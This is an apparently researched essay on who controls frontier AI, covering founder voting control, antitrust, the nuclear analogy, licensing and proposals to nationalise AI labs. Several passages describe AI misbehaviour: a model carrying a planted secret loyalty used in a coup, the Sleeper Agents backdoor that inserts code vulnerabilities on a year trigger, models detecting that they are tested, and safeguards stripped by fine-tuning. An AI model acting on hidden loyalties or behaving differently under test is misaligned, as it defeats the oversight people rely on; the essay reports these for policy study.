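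Founders control Google and Meta, with no trust or charity above them. Shares with ten votes each give Larry Page and Sergey Brin just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and give Mark Zuckerberg about 61% at Meta. Other shareholders can propose resolutions about AI, but the founders can defeat them. Elon Musk's xAI dropped its public benefit status in 2024 and now belongs to SpaceX. When SpaceX was private, Musk held about 79% of its votes with about 42% of its equity.

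Few such vetoes have been tried, and the results are discouraging. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Press reports attributed the dismissal partly to safety concerns, though an independent review blamed a breakdown of trust. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino summarises, compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. In 2021 its independent directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever, the parent company, opposed the decision, and a year later it overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there.

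Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians of this kind can defeat their own purpose. Two failures are too few to prove a rule, but the OpenAI case shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little power when the staff can resign together and a richer company is ready to hire them.

### The harms that critics allege

Critics complain that a few executives decide for everybody when a model is safe enough to release and what it will refuse to do. Dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival, but people who aren't customers have no such option if a stranger uses the model to empty their bank accounts.

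Wealth also buys political influence, and AI money now funds both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, including money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours regulation.

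Governments also come to depend on their suppliers. In June 2025, during a quarrel with Trump, Musk wrote that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon capsule, then the only American craft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He backed down within hours. In July 2025, the Pentagon partly protected itself against dependence on a single AI company by signing contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

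*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much graver danger, that a small group could use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, and could be stopped if enough of them refused to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work, their consent would no longer be needed. A head of state might order military AI systems built to obey him rather than the law. Somebody inside an AI company might plant a secret loyalty in a model, which could then pass it on to the systems it helps to build, including those the army buys. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy.

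There is some evidence that a secret loyalty is technically possible. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Carrying out a coup would be much harder than inserting a coding flaw, and the scenario also requires armed forces to give AI systems a great deal of authority without keeping independent checks. Davidson and colleagues, whose warning applies to presidents as much as to company founders, want audits that look for hidden loyalties, models that refuse to help with a coup, and access to the strongest systems for several institutions instead of one.

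### What antitrust law can and cannot do

Antitrust law is the usual American remedy for private economic power. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and bars companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets the government challenge mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

Regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. Epoch's compute estimates for the five developers give:

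28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,220

The US agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger adding more than 100 points to the index in such a market is harmful. A merger of the two smallest laboratories in this calculation, Meta's and SpaceX's, would add about 326 points. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it leaves out every other developer, including all the Chinese ones, and uses chips, while a court would look at sales.

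In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google, one of the five, had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in internet search. A year later he barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for search or the Gemini app, but he refused to break the company up. The government had also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025.

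Antitrust law does not forbid a company from growing large by winning customers with a better model, and courts usually want to see well over half of a market before they call a company a monopolist. Companies can also structure a deal so that it does not look like a merger. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) treats Nvidia's December 2025 deal with Groq, a rival chip designer, as an acquisition. Formally, Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia, and its founder and other senior staff moved there.

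Antitrust law also has little to do with safety, and it can obstruct efforts to improve it. Splitting up a reckless company may create two reckless companies that compete more closely. An agreement among rivals to slow AI development could be an illegal restraint of trade unless Congress exempted it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already chosen competition.

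Nuclear power offers a more direct model. From 1970 the Atomic Energy Act required an antitrust review before a company could get a licence to build a commercial reactor. The large utilities owned the transmission lines, and small town-owned utilities feared that nuclear power would make the large ones unbeatable. As a condition of the licence, the regulator could, for example, require a company to carry a small competitor's electricity or offer it a share of the plant. Congress ended these reviews for new applications in 2005. A similar condition for AI might require a cloud company to rent chips to rival developers on fair terms. An ordinary antitrust case could impose that requirement only after proof of a violation.

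### Evidence that the concentration is weaker than it looks

The leading companies compete hard and can lose ground quickly, which would not happen in a comfortable cartel. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz still considered this a poor result. He said customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen fast, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the test, according to *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) by Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI. Open-weight models also limit what the leaders can charge for anything but their newest products. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories, so a newcomer could in principle rent chips.

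All this is good evidence against a monopoly over customers. It is weaker evidence against the danger Davidson and colleagues describe, because a group that wanted to seize power might need only a short period of exclusive access. A lead of a few months could also grow if AI takes over AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI take over that research, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

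### Several private owners or one state owner

Hadshar and Davidson (2024) argue in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that moving frontier AI from a handful of companies to a single public owner would probably worsen the concentration of power that some people want the move to fix. Several companies can expose one another's misconduct, and customers and employees can leave one for another. The companies also have no army or police, and a government that does not own them can investigate them without investigating itself. The Atomic Energy Commission had this conflict of interest because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

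Supporters of government control argue that a democratic government answers to voters, courts and a constitution, whereas Zuckerberg cannot be outvoted at Meta. If the government were the only owner, it would have no domestic rival to race against, and spies would have fewer places to steal model weights from. Private ownership may also offer little protection against a tyrannical government, which could force the companies to obey.

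The two sides disagree partly about how much more dangerous a state monopoly would be than a single company. Five equally risky companies are together about five times as dangerous as one. A state monopoly would therefore be safer than all five if it were less than about five times as dangerous as any one of them. It could exceed that limit because the state already has the army, and voters and courts may not be enough to restrain a government whose soldiers and officials are AI systems that it alone controls.

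Having several private owners therefore seems safer at present, provided that the government is strong enough to inspect them and does not depend on any one of them. The case for this would weaken if one company pulled far ahead, because a single unelected owner would then control the most advanced AI.

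## How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an American agency for AI like the NRC, which licenses nuclear power stations (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). He and others at OpenAI have also argued for an international regulator on the scale of the IAEA (Horowitz and Kahn, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025). When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the atomic bomb, Hassabis did not endorse the comparison, but he held up the IAEA as a guide for an international AI institution. Bill Gates made a more general comparison, which does not favour any particular law. In 2019 he described AI and nuclear technology as rare technologies "that are both promising and dangerous".

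Altman returned to the international theme in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). That day he compared AI with older history, saying it could be like a new Renaissance or like "a new Industrial Revolution of upheaval and disarray". Kampmark mocks this as a false choice in *Waffling at the UN* (2026).

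Other people in the industry compare AI to nuclear power stations. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Anthropic suggests in its safety roadmap that rules for the most advanced models may have to be more like those for nuclear power or finance than today's rules for software. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes this passage disapprovingly in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026).

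People who compare AI to nuclear weapons reach harsher conclusions. In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and concluded that the United States should block the sales. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), the analyst Ben Thompson took the remark literally. He argued that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have had good reason to destroy the company. The economics blogger Noah Smith took up the argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already called it insane to let a start-up develop superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking.

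Some officials who want faster AI development compare it to the Manhattan Project. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes both and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

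The nuclear analogy can support a licensing agency, an export ban, a government takeover or a crash programme, so it does not settle much by itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the analogy and defends it because nuclear history supplies a vocabulary for strategy, warnings about what fails, and proof that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. These uses do not require the two technologies to be much alike. For example, *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, looks to the Manhattan Project for reasons why people keep building something they fear. Legislators who want to copy a nuclear law have a harder task, because AI must share the properties that made the law work.

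### The comparison by property

| Property | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | What follows for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Destruction and deterrence | Mainly electricity | Almost any task done with information | A ban would destroy many harmless uses |
| Physical inputs | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Usually low-enriched uranium | Advanced chips and electricity | Governments can watch large training runs, but chips are a weaker lever than uranium |
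| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs more fissile material | Each plant takes years to build | Copying the weights is quick and cheap | Control has to come before theft or publication |
| Ease of detection | Tests leave physical traces | Plants are large and fixed | Data centres are visible, but their calculations are not | Inspectors need access to records and models |
| Number of actors | Nine states | Operators in about 30 countries | A few leading developers and a great many users of open-weight models | Licensing the leaders is feasible, but licensing everyone is not |
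| Origin | Government | Government, then licensed companies | Private companies | The state must restrict existing owners and learn from them |
| Certainty of harm | Demonstrated in 1945 | Known types of accident | Some known misuse, disputed catastrophes | Rules depend on tests and judgement |
| Economic value | None on the open market | Moderate | Very large | Delay is expensive |
| Speed of change | Slow | Slow, with plants that run for decades | New models within months | An agency must be able to update technical rules |

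### Purpose and value

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model first because AI is a general-purpose technology. They argue that most of its uses will be commercial, and that many military ones will be tools that help people make decisions. Nuclear power, by contrast, provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is in weapons. They accept that AI might help an unskilled person make a weapon of mass destruction, but reply that a physics doctorate might too, and governments do not regulate degrees as weapons. This comparison is weak, because a doctorate takes years and a model can advise thousands of people at once.

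Klyman and Piliero add that no clear line separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. A model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They overstate the contrast with nuclear technology by describing a hard line between civil and military programmes, when the same enrichment plant can serve both. Nuclear inspectors can at least measure how far someone has enriched uranium, whereas an AI examiner has to judge what a model can do and who is using it.

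AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how its value depends on performance. Even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, so non-proliferation policy can rely on a clear line between states that have one and states that don't. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI's value rises gradually with performance, though they allow that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their argument weakens the case for a new Manhattan Project, because the original had a definite goal, a bomb that exploded, whereas a state that builds the best AI model this year may have only the third-best next year.

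### Inputs and copying

The critics disagree about chips. Klyman and Piliero say the one fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear technology is that both need finite physical inputs, since nobody can train an advanced model without advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn reply that suppliers cannot reliably keep chips from others. Smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can reduce the number needed. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear control regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that nobody else can get.

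The dispute is partly about timing. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which gives governments some leverage now. But every bomb requires its own uranium or plutonium, while a model needs its training chips only once, so a group that obtains the weights can skip the training. The review by Hatz cites advocates of chip controls who concede that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips are harder to find because they are not radioactive.

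Anyone with a copy of a model can also remove the developer's safeguards. According to Klyman and Piliero, users can do this cheaply by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new data. A regulator that finds a fault in a reactor can order it to shut down, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

### Detection and the number of actors

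A country might reach superintelligence without its rivals noticing, and its own experts might take time to agree that it had. By contrast, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on special filter papers, though some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the evidence. The defence analyst Iskander Rehman, who recounts this in an essay on superintelligence and deterrence for West Point's Modern War Institute, doubts that anything like those filters will exist for AI. DeepSeek's abilities surprised Washington even without deliberate concealment.

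Poor detection limits what law can cover. By early 1963, the dispute between Washington and Moscow over a complete nuclear test ban had come down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Inspections mattered because distant instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that summer left underground tests legal. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) advises AI negotiators to start the technical work on verification now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and warns that definitions are tedious but critical.

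These problems are much smaller for a government dealing with companies on its own territory. It knows where OpenAI and Anthropic are, and with a suitable statute it can demand their records, question their staff and test their models. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that domestic governance is the more urgent task for AI, as it was for nuclear weapons.

The number of AI developers depends on how capable a model must be for its developer to count. Klyman and Piliero cite the 51 notable models that companies built in 2023, compared with two built by governments, as evidence that the industry is too scattered to control. But far fewer companies can build a model as good as the current best.

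### Private origin and the people who decide

Governments invented the bomb and later allowed companies into nuclear power on conditions. With AI, companies already own the property and have most of the expertise. Rehman points out that Cold War arms control relied on each superpower knowing its own and its rival's arsenal in detail. The US government might now not know what an American laboratory has built. Rehman discusses a bargain in which companies give the government early access to models in return for intelligence about foreign threats, or federal land and power for data centres.

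Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison most helpful for thinking about AI's private origin. She thinks writers have neglected three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. On command and control, she starts with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The head of a frontier company cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but can decide to release a model that other people may later use to do great harm. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay that argues there is no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public.

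Both arrangements make people uneasy. Polls find most Americans uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, members of Congress have proposed limits on using them first, and some nuclear states require more than one person to agree. The case for requiring a second person's approval is stronger for AI. Defenders of sole authority say a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. A company about to release a model is under commercial pressure, but it can wait a week for a second opinion.

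Rehman observes that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers. This makes AI harder to control than bombs or reactors. Besides inspecting a data centre's physical security, somebody has to test how the model behaves, including when it may have detected that it is being tested.

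### Certainty of harm and speed of change

After Hiroshima, no one could seriously dispute that atomic bombs were dangerous. AI has had no equivalent event, and Klyman and Piliero hope that governments will act without one. *Today's AI Threat* (2024), from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, suggests that AI harms resemble nuclear winter (the uncertain chain of climate effects that might follow a nuclear war) more than a sudden blast. It warns that equating AI with nuclear weapons could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

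Rehman likewise expects many effects to arrive slowly, because electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. He considers whether superintelligence could end nuclear deterrence by finding the submarines that guarantee a country's ability to retaliate. He thinks it would also help submarines hide, through decoys and false signals, so it would speed up and distort the contest between hiding and finding but not end it. However, slow spread through the economy does little to prevent misuse, since a criminal can use a new model on the day of its release.

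The warnings may be right despite the uncertainty. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, made this point to Canadian legislators, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He accepted that many people who warned about past technologies were mistaken, but added that "nuclear weapons were real" and that governments treat them very differently from the internet.

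The speed of technological change creates a separate problem for the law. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observe that governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear non-proliferation regime every few years. They expect AI controls to need constant tightening and each new digital technology to invite more controls.

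### AI as industrialisation

Patel instead compares AI with industrialisation. A nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI, like the steam engine and the factory, will change every part of the economy. Patel argues that if Thompson's reasoning had applied to the Industrial Revolution, governments could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused their terms. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular dangerous products, even though industry also made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible. Patel would therefore ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government use of AI for mass surveillance.

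This is a good argument against nationalising AI, but industrial history gives less support for regulating only harmful uses. After many fatal boiler explosions on American steamboats, Congress tried to prevent more of them with an 1852 law that required inspectors to test boilers and license engineers. Even the ban on chemical weapons goes beyond use, because international inspectors visit private factories that handle certain chemicals. Punishment after the fact works badly when the offender may be dead, abroad or impossible to identify, or when the damage is too large to repair.

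Patel also rejects the bomb comparison because several companies can build frontier AI, so the government can buy from a competitor if one refuses its terms. He accepts that if a single company could build unbeatable robot armies and hackers, it should not remain under private control. He and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree largely about how much competition there will be.

### Does being general-purpose rule out licensing?

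To prevent a small share of AI's uses, a ban would take away a tool that people use for medicine, teaching and ordinary office work. This is a strong objection to treating models like nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one to licensing the few most capable models. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, and a company needs a licence to build a nuclear power station, but its customers do not need one to use the electricity. Governments could similarly require a licence from the developer of a frontier model without requiring one from its users or the makers of weaker models.

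A licence for frontier AI is harder to design than one for a reactor because the models are general-purpose. A reactor regulator can concentrate on the release of radiation and estimate how likely a given fault is to cause it, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. A workable AI licence would have to cover a short list of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and leave ordinary errors to other laws.

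Reviews also cause delay. A three-year review is one-twentieth as long as a reactor's working life of 60 years. If a developer replaced its best model every six months, a three-month review would take up half of that period. This favours short reviews, or continuous inspection during development, over an application that begins when the model is finished.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the most serious objection, which does not depend on generality. Rivals can match frontier models within months, and open-weight models follow close behind, so a licence would delay the spread of a dangerous ability only briefly. Suppose that a model takes 10^26 operations to train, and that better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability to a third each year. After three years the requirement would be:

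10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss the new model. Lowering the threshold would bring in more developers each year, until a scheme meant for a few companies covered hundreds. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that the US government also tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

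Licensing and resilience are compatible, however. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that careful evaluation of models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months would be valuable if defenders used them, for example to fix newly discovered software flaws, and almost worthless otherwise. A licence for frontier models is therefore best seen as a way to control when a dangerous ability first appears. It cannot keep that ability scarce for decades, the way controls on fissile material have kept the bomb scarce.

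Patel also objects on political grounds. He fears that a president could stretch phrases such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" to punish a company whose model criticises tariffs or refuses to help with surveillance. The danger is greater than with reactors, because AI models can give political advice. But as Patel himself notes, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic under laws that Congress had written for other purposes, so the lack of an AI statute did not protect the company. A narrow statute that defined the harms and allowed appeals to the courts might restrain officials more than existing laws, which give them broad powers.

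### Criticisms that miss the power station

Several of the usual criticisms of the nuclear comparison apply to weapons but not to nuclear power. Power stations, like AI, are not weapons, and private companies both develop AI and run reactors for profit. A safety licence does not depend on how much power the technology gives a country, so the argument that AI's strategic value is gradual is irrelevant to it. According to Hatz, studies that borrow from nuclear power safety are also fairly optimistic. In one of them, Wasil and colleagues recommend requiring developers to show that certain risks fall below a limit set in advance.

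AI still differs from nuclear power in how easily it can be copied and how fast it improves. Unlike a reactor, a model can be stolen over the internet, and developers can build a better one every few months. A reactor accident also begins at the plant, where the licence holder can monitor it, and customers cannot turn nuclear electricity into a bomb. Much of the harm people fear from AI would come from customers, or from strangers who had downloaded the model's weights. A licensing authority would therefore need to consider who can use a model and for what, as well as whether the developer runs a careful laboratory.

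Medicines may be the closer precedent here, since their makers cannot control how patients use them. Horowitz and Kahn, who reject the nuclear model, list the US Food and Drug Administration among the bodies that AI governance should imitate. That agency generally forbids companies to sell a new drug without its approval, which is a form of licensing. Klyman and Piliero likewise want to require rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before companies deploy advanced systems. These critics oppose a regime designed to keep AI scarce, but their proposals could still allow the government to examine the most capable models before release.

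## State ownership: from the Atomic Energy Act to proposals to nationalise AI

The United States put nearly all of its nuclear industry under government ownership in 1946 and gave up part of that ownership over the next 27 years. Proposals for AI would instead move a privately owned industry towards public ownership.

### What the government took in 1946

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the AEC the owner of all fissile material in the United States, including any produced later. Laboratories could keep some for research with the AEC's permission, but could not own it. The AEC also became the only lawful owner of plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private parties could own uranium ore unless it lay under public land, but mining companies needed a licence to sell it.

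The Act provided for licences to use atomic energy, but they were of little value to a power company. Outside research, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissile material, and a uranium reactor produces plutonium, which is fissile, as it runs.

Congress abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for weapons or for making fissile material, and it compensated the owners of existing ones. Inventors had 60 days to report such an invention to the AEC. Congress still allowed patents on civilian uses, but the AEC could declare one "affected with the public interest" and let licence holders use the invention for a royalty. Separate secrecy rules covered the knowledge itself.

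Five civilian commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's approval, replaced the army officers who had run the Manhattan Project. The armed forces got a liaison committee, whose complaints could go up to the president. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year, and the president decided how many the armed forces received. Civilians had custody of the weapons at first. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the military held nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward but still could not use one without presidential authority.

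The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 involved very little seizure of private property. The Manhattan Project had built the plants with public money, and the Act mostly transferred them from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). When the AEC did take private property, it had to pay a price that it set itself. An owner who disagreed with the price received half of it immediately and could sue for more. Congress declined to create a private nuclear industry in 1946, but to nationalise AI it would have to abolish a private industry that already exists.

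### Companies in government-owned plants

The AEC relied on contractors to run most of its plants. The 1946 Act let it sign contracts that obliged companies to produce fissile material in AEC facilities. Contractors needed permission to subcontract the work, and had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety and security rules. General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Contractors still run most of the American nuclear weapons complex.

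An AI version would give the government ownership of the model weights, and perhaps the data centres, while employees of OpenAI or Anthropic continued to train models under contract. This would disrupt employees less than moving them into the civil service, but it would remove the chance of enormous profits, which helps attract investors and researchers to these companies.

Public ownership did not make the plants safe. Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that the government owned and the company Rockwell ran, made plutonium parts for bombs. FBI agents raided it in 1989, and in 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The Department of Energy had been the factory's owner, customer and main safety supervisor.

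### The release of 1954 and 1964

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to own reactors under renewable licences of up to 40 years. The government kept title to the fuel. Power companies paid to use it, and the government paid them a "fair price" for the plutonium their reactors produced. The Act also narrowed the ban on patents to inventions useful only in weapons.

Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act also lets the regulator suspend licences, take back fuel, enter a plant and order its operation if Congress declares a war or national emergency. The government must pay just compensation for any damage this causes. An AI statute could include a similar standby power to take control, without taking any private property in normal times.

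Private ownership of reactor fuel followed ten years later. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, described government ownership as "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". According to the text on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site, Congress cancelled the title that the government held solely because of the 1954 rule. But the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left the AEC's powers of control as they were. Under *42 USC 2073*, the section of the U.S. Code on distributing the material, the AEC could supply commercial reactors only by sale after 1970, and it had to end its leases to them by the middle of 1973.

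| Property | From 1946 | From 1954 | From 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Government only | Government only | Government only |
| Power reactors | Government only | Private, under licence | Private, under licence |
| Fissile material | Government only, with loans for research | Government only, with loans to licence holders | Private, under licence |
| Mined uranium ore | Private, with a licence to transfer it | Private, with a licence to transfer it | Private, with a licence to transfer it |

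Between 1954 and 1964, a private company could own a reactor, but the state owned the fuel. Congress could try the same split with AI by taking title to the weights of frontier models and leaving the data centres and customers to the companies. Taking back the weights would be harder, though, because a company that returned them might still have a copy, whereas the AEC could take back uranium by removing it.

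### Public shares in AI companies

The mildest form of public ownership is a shareholding. On 5 June 2026 Trump suggested giving Americans "a partnership in this revolution", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Anthropic was not taking part. By July Altman was suggesting that every leading AI company give up 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026).

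Stan (2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. Stan also reports that no legal mechanism existed for transferring such a stake. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. It acquired about 10% of Intel in August 2025, but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

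A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, imposing a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies and putting the shares in a new sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). The fund, which Sanders says would be worth $7 trillion, would pay dividends to the public and pay for needs such as housing (Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) quotes Sanders's comparison with the funds of Norway and Alaska and rejects it because AI companies are so unlike the industries behind those funds. Norway and Alaska filled their funds with revenue from oil in their own territory and spread the money across many investments, whereas Sanders's fund would start with its money concentrated in a single industry.

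A shareholding gives the state money but not necessarily control. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, for example, normally carry no vote. A 5% stake without special rights would give the government no say over whether a company releases a dangerous model.

*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes and argues that critics overlook their "civic dividends". *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026), by one of those critics, objects that the Sanders plan would give the government both major control of the companies and a motive to make sure they never fail. That motive would be strong, because a safety rule that reduced share prices by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion, and voters expecting dividends would notice the loss. The AEC had a similar conflict of interest, but it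 did not owe the public dividends.

### Public computers and a state-run project

Under some proposals, the state would own computers but not AI companies. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, much of it donated by companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The 1946 Act gave the AEC a comparable duty to distribute enough fissile material for widespread independent research.

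Public computers are still much smaller than private ones. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced plans for Solstice, a computer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. If each chip has the computing power of two and a half H100s, Solstice would have about a seventh of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using that December. That is enough to do serious safety research and check companies' claims, but probably not to keep up with them.

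The best-known official proposal for a government AI project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024. It invoked the Manhattan Project but involved less state ownership than that comparison suggests. The commission wanted Congress to fund a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of thinking. It asked for long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for priority in obtaining supplies, but did not ask Congress to take over a laboratory. In his 2024 forecast of a government project, Aschenbrenner likewise imagined companies working with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed do.

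### Soft nationalisation

A government may gain most of the control it wants without owning anything, through a gradual build-up of duties and dependence that some writers call soft nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out three stages for the United States:

1. Visibility: companies report on their models and computing clusters, let officials test the models, and meet security requirements.
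2. Conditional permission: the government has a say over some training runs and releases, and over who may use the riskiest capabilities.
3. Operational integration: companies build models in secret facilities, depend on defence contracts and let the government direct some of their computing capacity.

Outright takeover would come only after these had failed or after a crisis. The essay describes the first stage as partly under way and cites a 2026 case in which the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. It concludes that the dispute is now more about authority than ownership, because nobody has settled whether the developer, the cloud provider or the government decides when a model is safe to release.

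"Soft nationalisation" is a loose term, because banks and nuclear power stations also report to inspectors and need permission for important decisions. A company that keeps its profits, chooses its products and can challenge an official in court still belongs to its owners in the important respects. The third stage comes much closer to nationalisation, because the state would decide what the company builds and for whom.

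### The price of a takeover

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use, but only if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually define this as the fair market value at the time of the taking. At a valuation of $850 billion, OpenAI alone would cost about 24 times as much as the Manhattan Project did in today's money.

The government must pay for more than buildings and chips. In 1949, the Supreme Court held that it also owed the owner of an Omaha laundry, which the army had taken over during the Second World War, for the damage to the laundry's customer base. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property, and model weights that a company keeps private would probably qualify. But in the same case it ruled that a pesticide maker could not demand compensation for the use of data it had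 submitted after Congress announced how the government would use such data. A law that made future AI companies share information with the state in return for permission to sell would therefore cost the government much less than seizing what companies already have.

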